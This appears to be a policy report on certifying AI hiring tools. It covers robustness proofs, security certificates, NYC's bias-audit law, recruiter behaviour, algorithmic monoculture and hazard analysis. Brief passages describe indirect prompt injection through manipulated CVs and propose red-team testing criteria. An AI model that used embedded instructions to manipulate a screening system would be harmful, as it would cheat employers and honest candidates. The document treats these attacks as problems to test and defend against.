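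For some models, researchers can replace testing with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size will alter the answer to a given input. For example, they might prove that a program will classify a photograph the same way as long as no pixel's brightness changes by more than 1%. The guarantee holds against any attacker who stays within that limit, however skilled. If a program classifies 700 of 1,000 test photographs correctly and the proof works for 550 of those 700, its "certified accuracy" is 55%.

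The proof covers only that model, those photographs and that type of change, so it does not cover a sticker over one corner of the picture. The guaranteed answer may also be wrong. For new photographs, the 55% is only an estimate from a sample. Proofs about text are harder to make useful, because a "small" change to a CV has no obvious definition. A vendor might prove that replacing words with listed synonyms never moves a score by more than two points, but that proof would not cover a candidate adding a sentence.

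Where no proof is available, testers have to attack the tool. Defences that pass fixed tests have often failed once testers adapted their attacks to them, so a list of known attacks that the tool blocked is weak evidence that it is secure.

Many vendors will instead show buyers a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it covers the company's procedures, within a scope the company defines. It is not evidence that anyone tried to manipulate the hiring tool.

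Such a certificate may not guarantee even basic security. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which Britain's science and technology department (DSIT) commissioned, surveyed 53 organisations that held ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the technical controls that Cyber Essentials requires. The sample is small, but the organisations were reporting on themselves and had little reason to understate their security.

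Certificates specifically for AI security also have gaps. The American certifier HITRUST says its certificate does not cover fairness, privacy or safety, and that it touches on most of the AI Act's security duties but not the Act's other concerns. An employer who sees only the logo may not know about these limits.

### The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity

CEN-CENELEC sent its draft standard prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), to the national standards bodies for enquiry in May 2026. The standard is meant to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which covers the cybersecurity of high-risk systems.

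The draft covers manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidential information, and flaws in the model. For each, it has sections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling the problem. It also defines "indirect prompt injection", in which an attacker embeds instructions in data that an AI system later processes, such as a document. A manipulated CV fits this definition.

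The draft's contents list looks promising because the chapter on testing has sections on the events in a system's life that trigger tests, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red-team testing (in which specialists play the attacker) and acceptance criteria. The free public sample stops before that chapter, so outsiders can't tell how strict the acceptance criteria are.

CEN-CENELEC acknowledge in the introduction that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the measures do not guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique is not "reasonably attainable", a provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. Some flexibility makes sense while the methods are immature, but a vendor that assesses its own hiring tool would also judge what was attainable.

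The draft standard prEN 18282 leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. A vendor could therefore follow it, protect its model well and still keep candidates' data on a badly protected server.

### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

Some of the best-known figures on whether certified organisations are safer come from Cyber Essentials, which requires five basic protections: firewalls, secure configuration, software updates, control of user access, and protection against malware. The basic certificate rests on a verified self-assessment, and the "Plus" version adds independent testing. The scheme has a clear threat model. The *Cyber Essentials brochure*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes it as an attack from the internet using publicly known tools.

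According to DSIT, 2022 data suggest that certified organisations made 80% fewer insurance claims than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) puts the figure at 92%. The UK government's February 2026 press release, *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals*, also gave 92%, as the figure for "last year", and presented it as proof that the scheme works. The release does not explain the method or the comparison group, and the figure may not be new.

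The organisations that seek certification are unusual. Infosecurity Magazine's *Senior Execs Falling Short on Cyber-Attack Preparedness, NCSC Warns* (2025) reports that about 35,000 of Britain's 5.5 million businesses, or 0.6%, held the certificate in May 2025. In DSIT's evaluation, organisations that had been through the scheme rated their concern about attacks at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for those that never had. They also thought it highly likely that they would have introduced the controls without the scheme. DSIT warns that they may be more disposed to security in the first place. The insurance could add to the difference, because eligible certified organisations get it free, whereas others may buy it because they expect to need it.

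Selection can also make certified organisations look worse. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) follows the same organisations over time. Organisations that had suffered a damaging incident were more likely to improve their adherence to all five controls afterwards, so the group with good controls includes many past victims. Size also complicates the comparison. Jasiak, MacKenzie and Tuvaandorj (2025), in *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security*, found that Canadian firms that rapidly adopt tools such as cloud services are more exposed to cyber threats, particularly if they are large. Customers may also be more likely to ask large firms for certificates.

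Selection would have to be very strong to explain all of an 80% difference. The controls also plausibly have an effect. DSIT cites a 2015 evaluation in which they mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities originating from the internet, while none were mitigated without them. Cyber Essentials therefore probably prevents some incidents, but nobody can tell how many without a comparison that accounts for who seeks certification.

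HITRUST's *Trust Report 2026* (2026) makes a bolder comparison: 99.62% of the environments it had certified reported no breach in 2025, whereas surveys suggest that over 40% of organisations have had one. The first figure covers a single year and only the certified part of each organisation, while the second covers whole organisations over a period HITRUST does not specify. Such figures also depend heavily on what counts as a breach, since 82% of the businesses in the British survey reported some kind of cyber incident.

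None of these figures measures attacks on AI models separately. The five Cyber Essentials controls would help keep intruders out of the vendor's servers, but they would not stop a manipulated CV submitted through the normal application form.

### A security criterion for the hiring tool

A certification scheme could ask for something more specific than "appropriate" security. The numbers below are only examples.

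| Part of the criterion | What the scheme would specify |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A candidate who can submit any document, apply repeatedly and see who gets an interview, but cannot enter the vendor's systems |
| Tester effort | Two independent specialists with 20 working days, full knowledge of the defences and freedom to change their approach |
| Pass mark | The testers find no repeatable way to lift an unsuitable CV above the employer's cut-off |
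| Expiry | When the vendor changes the model, its instructions or the accepted file types, and after 12 months in any case |
| Reporting and repair | The vendor informs the certifier and affected employers within three days of confirming a successful manipulation, repairs the tool within 30 days and helps employers recheck their rankings |

A pass would mean that two specialists failed to manipulate the tool in 20 days. Someone with six months might succeed, and the threat model excludes a thief with a stolen administrator password. But an employer could compare this certificate with one based on five days' work, which is impossible when both are just labelled "secure". The duties to report and repair matter because even a good test will miss some attacks.

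If a certificate expires whenever the system is updated, vendors might put off security fixes to keep it. The scheme could let urgent fixes go out immediately and require a short retest within two weeks. A new model would need the full security test before release. It would also need to be tested on a new random sample of ordinary CVs, because a defence against manipulated CVs may also reject honest ones. It could easily reject a candidate whose job is protecting AI systems and whose CV describes such attacks.

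## Can accountability be checked beyond the paperwork?

Security and fairness tests will both miss some failures, and a candidate whom the hiring tool wrongly rejects needs someone who has to answer for the mistake. Many schemes list accountability among their values, but they mostly require records under that heading.

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European officials, but the definition fits companies too. For the hiring tool, the actors are the vendor and the employer, and the forum might be a regulator, a court or a works council.

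The consequences can include bad publicity as well as fines. An ombudsman usually cannot punish anyone but can still be very effective at getting people redress. But Bovens thinks consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Transparency alone is not accountability, since there may be no particular person or body that examines what an organisation publishes. Consulting people beforehand is not accountability either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

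People also use "accountability" more loosely, to praise an organisation that behaves responsibly. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this accountability as a virtue and contrasts it with accountability as a mechanism. A certifier can hardly measure the virtue, but it can check whether a mechanism exists and works.

| Common criterion | What it contributes | What can still be missing |
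|---|---|---|
| Logs | Facts about what the tool did | Anyone outside the company with a right to see them |
| Technical documentation | An explanation of the design | A justification for rejecting a particular candidate |
| A named responsible person | An identifiable actor | A duty to answer to outsiders |
| A complaints channel | A way to ask questions | A reviewer who can overturn the decision |
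| An independent audit | An outside examination | Consequences if the result is bad |

A certifier is a forum, since it can question a vendor and refuse a certificate. But it judges only whether the vendor met the criteria, and the vendor pays it. A rejected candidate cannot ask it to review the decision in their case. The schemes described earlier mostly do not provide for judgement or consequences on behalf of the people affected.

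### New York's audit-and-publish law

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* bars employers from using such a tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and the date it started using the tool. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

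The auditor has to calculate impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The auditor is not required to calculate them for disability or for age, which is the basis of the complaint in the Workday case.

If a tool scores candidates, the auditor compares how many people in each group scored above the median. This comparison is poorly suited to a recruiter who opens only the top 20 applications. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply, and 100 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, even if the top 20 consist of 16 men and 4 women.

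New York City's Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for bias audits. In the city's sample audit of a tool that scores "culture fit", 25% of Asian women scored above the median, compared with 75% of people in the highest-scoring groups, an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with this result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might be breaking discrimination law, which a different city agency enforces.

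In Bovens's terms, employers have to inform the public, but they do not have to justify a bad ratio and nobody has to judge it. Employers can be fined for failing to do an audit or give notice, up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The law relies on candidates to avoid employers with bad results, and on employers to fear lawsuits.

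Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy the same hiring tool and have different duties, depending on how each says its recruiters use it.

### Who published, and who could lawfully stay silent

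For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in October and November 2023. The employers were a random sample from a list based largely on who had hired Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for employers such as warehouses or restaurants. The students searched as job-seekers might, for up to 30 minutes per employer, but did not apply for jobs. The team checked the students' findings and invited employers to correct mistakes.

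Of the 391 employers, only 18 (5%) had published an audit and 13 (3%) had published a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice.

Wright and colleagues stress that nobody outside the 391 companies knows how many of them the law covered. This means we can't conclude that 95% of the employers broke the law, although *Applied and Filtered*, a 2026 study of hiring in Barcelona, comes close to this conclusion when it calls all 391 "covered employers". Wright and colleagues call the situation "null compliance" and list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The right-hand column below applies the text of the law to each reason.

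| Why the students might have found nothing | Did the employer break the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It decided that its tool falls outside the law | No, if it applied the definition correctly |
| It sends its notices by post or email | Not as regards the notice, but it must still publish the audit |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
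| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It published the audit somewhere hard to find | Probably, because the rules require a "clear and conspicuous" place |

Of the 26 employers that replied to a survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and the researchers had no power to check. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply. That is lawful and may be a real effect of the law. Whether it helped candidates depends on how fair the recruiters are, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for recruiters' decisions.

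The best evidence that some employers broke the law comes from auditors. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have impact ratios below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low. Employers with bad results probably kept them private, though a few interviews cannot show how many did.

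They had a reason to, because a low ratio is useful evidence for anyone suing the employer, and a lawyer might well advise that a possible city fine is the smaller risk. The fines could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but the city would first have to notice the violation.

Wright and colleagues would reduce employers' discretion by applying the law to any tool that scores or ranks candidates, however the employer says it uses the result. Another option is to make employers explain why they think they are exempt. This would fit NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), in which the US government's telecommunications agency says that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that they work as claimed. Employers can currently stay silent, which leaves an inspector nothing to check, but an employer that filed a false explanation could face a penalty.

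### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of position. In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

The 53% is consistent with Wright and colleagues' nine in 386, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted in the 53% if even one is below 0.8. If an audit reported 30 ratios and each had an independent 2% chance of being below 0.8, about 45% of audits would contain at least one. The later study also covered more audits.

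Missing data make many of the good ratios doubtful. In 83% of audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some candidates, and in several the unknown candidates far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x candidates have no recorded group, the true selection rate for a group must lie between two extremes:

selected ÷ (known candidates + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (known candidates + x)

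Suppose an employer selected 45 of 100 women and half the men, for an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 20 candidates did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If all 20 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would be about 1.08.

In the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 under the worst assumption about candidates whose group is unknown. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If those candidates were distributed among groups like the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

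Some audits revealed even less. The city allows "test data" when an employer has too little real data, and sets no requirements for it. One such audit used scores from a random-number generator, which would make the groups look similar whatever the tool did. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city also lets auditors decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

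Employers may also share an audit that pools their data, even if they use the tool for different kinds of jobs. Pooling may hide disparities in some of those jobs. In the Barcelona study, *Applied and Filtered*, women were 51.5% of the people registered with a public employment agency and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the ratio between women's and men's shortlisting rates was 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.76 for full-time jobs. Similarly, a hiring tool's overall ratio could look acceptable even if women got interviews mainly for its customers' worst-paid vacancies.

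### One problem in 32, or seventeen

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mostly on complaints to enforce the law. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published. The City of New York says a complaint should include the tool's name and type, but a candidate who never received a notice is unlikely to know them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review covered July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case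 of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits.

The Comptroller found that the department did not use its workbook for these reviews or consult the city's technology office, though both were available. This is evidence of poor checking more than of widespread lawbreaking. The 17 were potential violations, and all 32 companies had published something, so little can be inferred from them about employers that published nothing.

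The department accepted most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt expect stronger enforcement, but their firm sells these audits and benefits if employers also expect it.

The department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, along with more money, more staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Algorithmic decisions are one of its priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. It is unclear whether any employer has yet paid a fine under Local Law 144. More inspectors would help with missing audits, but the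 law does not let them fine an employer for a bad ratio.

### Why the records still matter

Much of the criticism of New York's law depends on documents the law required employers to publish. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate their ranges only because employers had to report how many candidates were in each group and how many were in no group. The Comptroller's team could recheck the department's work because the 32 audits still existed.

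Employers or auditors often erased an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one report from their data because it disappeared before they had saved a proper copy. They recommend a central public archive, a standard format that computers can read, and a ban on overwriting old audits.

The Workday case shows why this matters to candidates. A complete log of who received a score and when would do much to settle whether the company's AI scored the people who joined the claim. Without one, even a court with wide powers may never find out.

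Wright and colleagues also think the paperwork has some effect of its own, because an employer that has to commission an audit must first ask what its software does and whether the software is needed. A scheme should therefore keep its documentation criteria, but specify how long records must be kept and who can demand to see them.

### Measuring whether anyone gets an answer

To find out whether accountability works, a certifier has to look at what happens to people who were wrongly rejected. Four indicators would help, though a vendor or employer could score well on any of them for reasons unrelated to accountability.

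| Indicator | What it would help to show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of candidates who know that software scored them | Whether people are in a position to object | Counting the notices an employer sent overstates it, and a survey misses people who don't reply |
| Time until a candidate gets an answer with reasons | Whether the answer comes while the job is still open | Employers can send quick standard replies or deal with easy cases first |
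| Share of challenged rejections that the employer reverses | Whether the reviewer can and does change decisions | A low share may mean an accurate tool or a reviewer who always agrees with it |
| Share of affected candidates whose applications the employer reconsiders after an incident | Whether finding a fault helps people it has already harmed | An employer that never looks for faults has no incidents to correct |

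In New York, the students in Wright and colleagues' study struggled to find notices and audits even with training, often clicking through 17 or more pages. *New Research*, by Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, concludes that job-seekers can't be expected to find or use them. A certifier should therefore ask a sample of candidates whether they knew about the tool, rather than check that a notice exists.

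The deadline for answers also needs to fit the pace of hiring. New York gives employers 30 days to answer a written request about the data a tool uses, and they may fill the vacancy before then.

The reversal rate is the easiest to misread. Suppose the hiring tool rejects 10,000 people, 20 of them object, and the employer reverses 10 of those decisions. The 50% reversal rate could mean that the tool makes many mistakes, or that only people with very strong cases objected. The certifier could check by having independent reviewers re-examine 200 randomly chosen unchallenged rejections. If they found 10 mistakes, or 5%, that would suggest about 500 wrong rejections among all the unchallenged ones, and the employer would have corrected only about 2% of its mistakes. With a sample of 200, the true number of unchallenged mistakes could be from about 240 to 900, but even at the lower end the employer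 would have corrected only about 4%.

The reviewers would need a fair standard of proof. Mukundan and colleagues argue that people should be able to challenge an assessment without proving an unknowable "true" trait. For example, a candidate whom the tool marked down for lack of diligence can point out that it wrongly counted two years of parental leave as unemployment, even though she cannot prove that she is diligent.

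Many employers will prefer to report how few complaints they receive. A low number may mean that the tool does little harm, or that the complaints channel doesn't work. A certifier can check the channel as the Comptroller's auditors did, by sending test complaints and counting how many reach someone who can act on them. If three out of four don't, then about 40 people probably tried to complain for every 10 complaints recorded, not counting those who never learned that software had scored them.

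## Which criteria reach beyond the model to the system around it?

Tests of hiring software don't cover many parts of the hiring process, such as the complaints channel and how far down the list of candidates the recruiter reads. How far the recruiter reads can determine whether a certified tool treats people fairly.

Suppose 200 people apply for a job, and 20 of the women and 20 of the men are suitable. The tool ranks 15 of those women and 15 of those men in its top 60. A recruiter who reads only those 60 files misses a quarter of each group, and an assessor who tests the tool at that cut-off finds no gap between women and men. But the top ten includes only two of the suitable women and six of the suitable men, so a recruiter who stops there misses 90% of the suitable women and 70% of the suitable men. If the recruiter reads all 200 files, the tool excludes nobody.

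Even a perfect ranking would leave out 30 of the 40 suitable people if the recruiter read only ten files. Much of the harm therefore comes from the recruiter's workload, which the vendor does not control.

One response has been to judge a ranking by how much attention each candidate gets, because recruiters look mostly at the top. Singh and Joachims proposed this in 2018, according to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026). It helps only if the assessor knows how recruiters read the ranking. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri, 2023) describes a large European company where recruiters aimed to spend one minute per candidate. Some searched the whole pool, while others stopped once they had enough acceptable people. Recruiters also chose the order in which they viewed candidates, which could be alphabetical by last name. In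 simulations, a recruiter who tired over time and stopped early met a quota for a protected group but still treated similar candidates differently.

### The same recommendations, with and without recruiters

Recruiters can also make results fairer. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Jobindex's recruiters search a CV database for people to contact. Software first recommends 100 candidates, whom the recruiters may ignore. The study compared the rates at which each process picked women and men from the database.

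| Who picks the candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| The software, if Jobindex contacted its top candidates automatically | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who ignored the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations, then searched for more people | 0.85 |

The software fails a 0.8 criterion on its own but passes when recruiters use it. However, recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, partly based on how difficult the vacancy looked, so the gap between the last two rows may reflect differences in the jobs. The study also used everyone in the database as the comparison group, rather than only suitable candidates, and one of its two authors works for Jobindex. Even so, the gap between 0.70 and 0.85 is large enough that testing the software alone is a poor guide to whom Jobindex contacts.

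### When many employers buy one tool

Suppose the tool misses 20% of suitable people. If ten employers used ten unrelated tools with that miss rate, a suitable candidate who applied to all ten would have about a one in ten million chance of being missed by all of them. If all ten employers use the same tool, with the same settings and for similar jobs, the chance is 20%.

Real cases lie between these extremes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 3.4 million people whom the vendor pymetrics assessed for 156 employers. Applicants play online games, and a model for each position compares their play with that of current employees. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected by every model, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If each model had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, these figures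 would be about 3% and 0.02%.

Some of the excess may be deserved, since Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of the applicants' ability. They compared their data with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to large American employers. Rejections in that experiment looked independent, but the researchers had made the applications about equally appealing, so there was less reason for rejections to cluster.

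A simulation gives better evidence that the rejected people were not hopeless candidates. In it, 495 models assessed 939 applicants, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But people would have to apply for about 25 positions to reduce their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions were independent.

Pooling the results across positions also hid differences between groups. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But about 11% of positions had a ratio significantly below 0.8 for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. These figures cover only people who stated their race, which most did not. An assessor certifying the vendor's models as a whole could have passed them all.

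Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared tools leave more people jobless. If three candidates compete for two jobs, one will not get a job, whether or not the employers share a ranking. A shared tool can also make discrimination easier to find, because an investigator has only one ranking to examine. They are right that better screening does not create vacancies. But a scheme meant to reduce the number of suitable people who lose out through misjudgement should still consider whether one mistake follows the same person from employer to employer.

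Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared tool eliminates second opinions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models employers that take turns hiring their favourite remaining candidate. If they all use one ranking, the same errors affect every employer's choice. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) explains that decisions can then get worse overall, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate for each employer on its own. Combining several algorithms into one might recover the lost information, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical.

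### What an abstraction leaves out

Software engineers manage complexity through abstraction, treating a component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that this goes wrong with fairness, because fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as employment, and the software is only one part of them. The paper describes five "traps", which the table applies to hiring.

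| Trap | What designers overlook | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The people who act on the output | The vendor tests the scores, but the recruiter reads only ten files |
| Portability | Differences between settings | A hospital buys a tool developed for office jobs |
| Formalism | Aspects of fairness that no formula captures | Miss rates are equal, but nobody answers objections |
| Ripple effect | Changes in behaviour that the tool causes | Recruiters stop questioning a score that looks rigorous |
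| Solutionism | The possibility that technology is not the best answer | The employer could attract fewer unsuitable applications with a clearer advertisement |

Their main example of the framing trap comes from American courts. A vendor might guarantee that a tool for assessing defendants keeps racial disparities below a certain level at the recommended thresholds. That guarantee may no longer hold if judges follow only some of the tool's recommendations, and it may be worthless if they reject recommendations more often for one group.

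Selbst and colleagues call it a category error to apply "fair" to technology apart from its social context. That seems too strong as advice to a certifier, because a tool that marks women down for being women will cause trouble almost anywhere, and a test of the model can detect this. But passing such a test cannot establish that the whole process is fair. Their practical suggestion, to draw the boundary of the analysis around at least one technical and one social element, is easier to use. For this tool, the obvious pair is the ranking and the recruiter who reads it.

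### A hazard analysis of the hiring tool

Safety engineers have a method for systems that can fail even when every part works. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of controlling the whole system. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The sensors reported the vibration as a touchdown, so the computer switched off the engine in mid-air. Every part worked as designed, but the computer had incorrect information about the craft's position.

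*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out for practitioners the four steps of Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. They then map who controls what and what information comes back to each controller. Next they look for control actions that would create a hazard, and finally for the reasons a controller might take them. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts the method to AI, notes that the controller can be an algorithm, a person or an organisation.

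For the hiring tool, the loss is that a suitable person misses out on a job because the process misjudged them. The hazard is that a suitable application sits where nobody will read it, which is not yet a loss because the recruiter could still open it.

The vendor controls the model and the settings it permits, the hiring manager controls the cut-off and the recruiter's time, and the recruiter decides which files to open. The manager learns how quickly vacancies fill and how well new employees do, but nobody learns anything about the people in the unread files. Like the spacecraft's computer, the manager can act on a false assumption, here that those files contain nobody worth interviewing.

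*Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways a control action can be hazardous. Analysts turn each unsafe action into a constraint that prevents it.

| How control goes wrong | Unsafe action in hiring | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes a necessary action | The recruiter opens no file below the cut-off, although suitable people are there | The recruiter must read a random sample of those files |
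| Somebody takes a harmful action | The manager sets a cut-off of ten for a tool tested at 60 | The manager must stay within the range the vendor tested |
| The action comes too early or too late | The recruiter sends rejections before reading the sample | Rejections must wait until someone has read the sample |
| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | The vendor keeps rejecting the same suitable person for similar jobs | The vendor must look for repeated rejections and have people review them |

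### Three criteria from the analysis

An assessor could check these constraints with three criteria. The numbers are only examples.

The first covers how employers use the tool. The vendor states the minimum number of files a recruiter must read per vacancy and tests the tool at that number. The employer's logs must then show that recruiters read at least that many in 95% of vacancies. Recruiters may open a file without reading it, so the assessor should also check how long files stay open.

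The second concerns the unread files. Every six months, the employer draws 300 at random from vacancies still open and mixes them with ordinary applications, so that reviewers see neither the score nor where the file came from. The reviewers judge whether each applicant is at least as good as the weakest person invited to interview. If 18 of the 300 are, or 6%, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 9%, and the employer meets a limit of 10%. An employer that fails has to give recruiters time to read more files or stop using the tool for that type of job.

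For the third, the vendor identifies people who applied to at least five of its customers for similar jobs and were rejected by all of them. Independent reviewers read a random sample of their applications without seeing the scores. If they judge more than one in ten of these applicants suitable, the vendor must investigate and correct the cause. Identifying these people requires linking their applications across employers, which needs a legal basis under data protection law. It also creates a list of repeatedly rejected people, so the criterion should forbid showing it to employers.

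Applying these criteria would cost less than giving hundreds of candidates a work sample, but the criteria rely on reviewers' judgement of CVs, and reviewers may share the recruiters' prejudices.

### Other ways to assess the wider system

A certifier can stay close to ordinary product testing and certify the tool for one use, such as hiring for office jobs at employers that read at least 60 files per vacancy. Buyers can understand that certification and use it to compare tools. But the certification lapses as soon as someone changes the use, and the vendor may not notice. Ferrario imagines hospital engineers who modify a triage system through an interface the provider does not oversee, while the provider insists it is still the same system.

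An assurance case is a structured argument that links a main claim to smaller claims and each of those to evidence. Industries such as nuclear power and railways have long used assurance cases for safety. For hiring, the main claim might be that suitable women miss out on jobs at this employer no more often than suitable men, with separate branches for the model, the recruiters and the complaints channel. A Validity Case similarly examines one inference, whereas an assurance case can cover the whole process.

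The format makes gaps visible to a sceptical reader, but the people using it start from the conclusion they want. A British inquiry into the 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe. Starting from losses instead of claims may help. *E-LENS* (2025) does this by using STPA in its method for AI ethics assurance.

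Z-Inspection, a method from an international network led by the computer scientist Roberto Zicari, uses teams of engineers, lawyers, ethicists and specialists in the relevant field. They work through scenarios of how people will use a system, relate the problems they find to the EU's ethics guidelines, and recommend changes. One team examined Danish software that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. In a randomised trial, the software recognised more cases than dispatchers did, but alerting the dispatchers did not significantly improve their recognition. This result supports assessing how people use a system as well as the model, though the trial tested the software and not Z-Inspection. The evidence on the method is mostly case studies by people who took part in the assessments.

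The most relevant trial for recruitment, *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026), adapted an older form of hazard analysis and applied it to real hiring at a machinery company and a public university. Up to 27% of the elements in a process had a fairness hazard. Staff agreed that the hazards were relevant and that most of the proposed remedies, such as independent review and collective decisions, were appropriate, but warned that circumstances might prevent some of them. The study did not test whether hiring became fairer. Analysts using the method also discuss their ratings until they agree, so agreement within a team is weak evidence that another team would find the same hazards.

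Monitoring after release can catch what all these analyses miss. Jobindex never retrained its model during the 27 months of Kaya and Bogers's study, yet the ratio for its top recommendations rose by about 0.002 a month, probably because the mix of CVs changed. A test at launch would therefore have become outdated. But monitoring finds harm only after it has begun.

Joint assessment would examine the vendor and the employer together. A Dutch public employment agency's tender for a system that matches people with jobs suggests what might otherwise be missed. In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) found that the tender's requirements set no minimum performance level, included no complaints route and did not refer to non-discrimination law. A supplier could therefore satisfy the tender without addressing any of these. Nobody had built the system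 yet, and the agency may have had its own complaints procedure, so the study identifies risks rather than actual harm. A joint assessment would make someone responsible for each gap, but it would be expensive to repeat for every employer.

For most employers, a certificate for one use combined with monitoring seems the best value. Expert teams and joint assessments make more sense for employers that hire thousands of people a year, or for a vendor's first few customers.

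### Can anyone audit "systemic thinking"?

Cihon and colleagues recommend that certification programmes "embody and promote systemic thinking". This would not work as a criterion because assessors could interpret it too differently. One might accept a workshop and a diagram, while another might demand evidence that the employer had changed its cut-off. Consultants would soon sell employers a standard diagram to meet the requirement. As in Wijen's trade-off, a criterion meant to prevent means-ends decoupling would instead encourage empty compliance.

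The objection holds against that wording, but a scheme can require a reasoned analysis and then test its predictions. Before launch, the vendor and the employer would have to write down how many files recruiters will read, how many suitable applicants will be among those left unread, and why. Suppose they predict that at most 5% of unread applicants will be good enough for an interview, but reviewers find 36 in a sample of 300, or 12%. Two assessors who disagree about the analysis's diagrams can still agree that the analysis was wrong.

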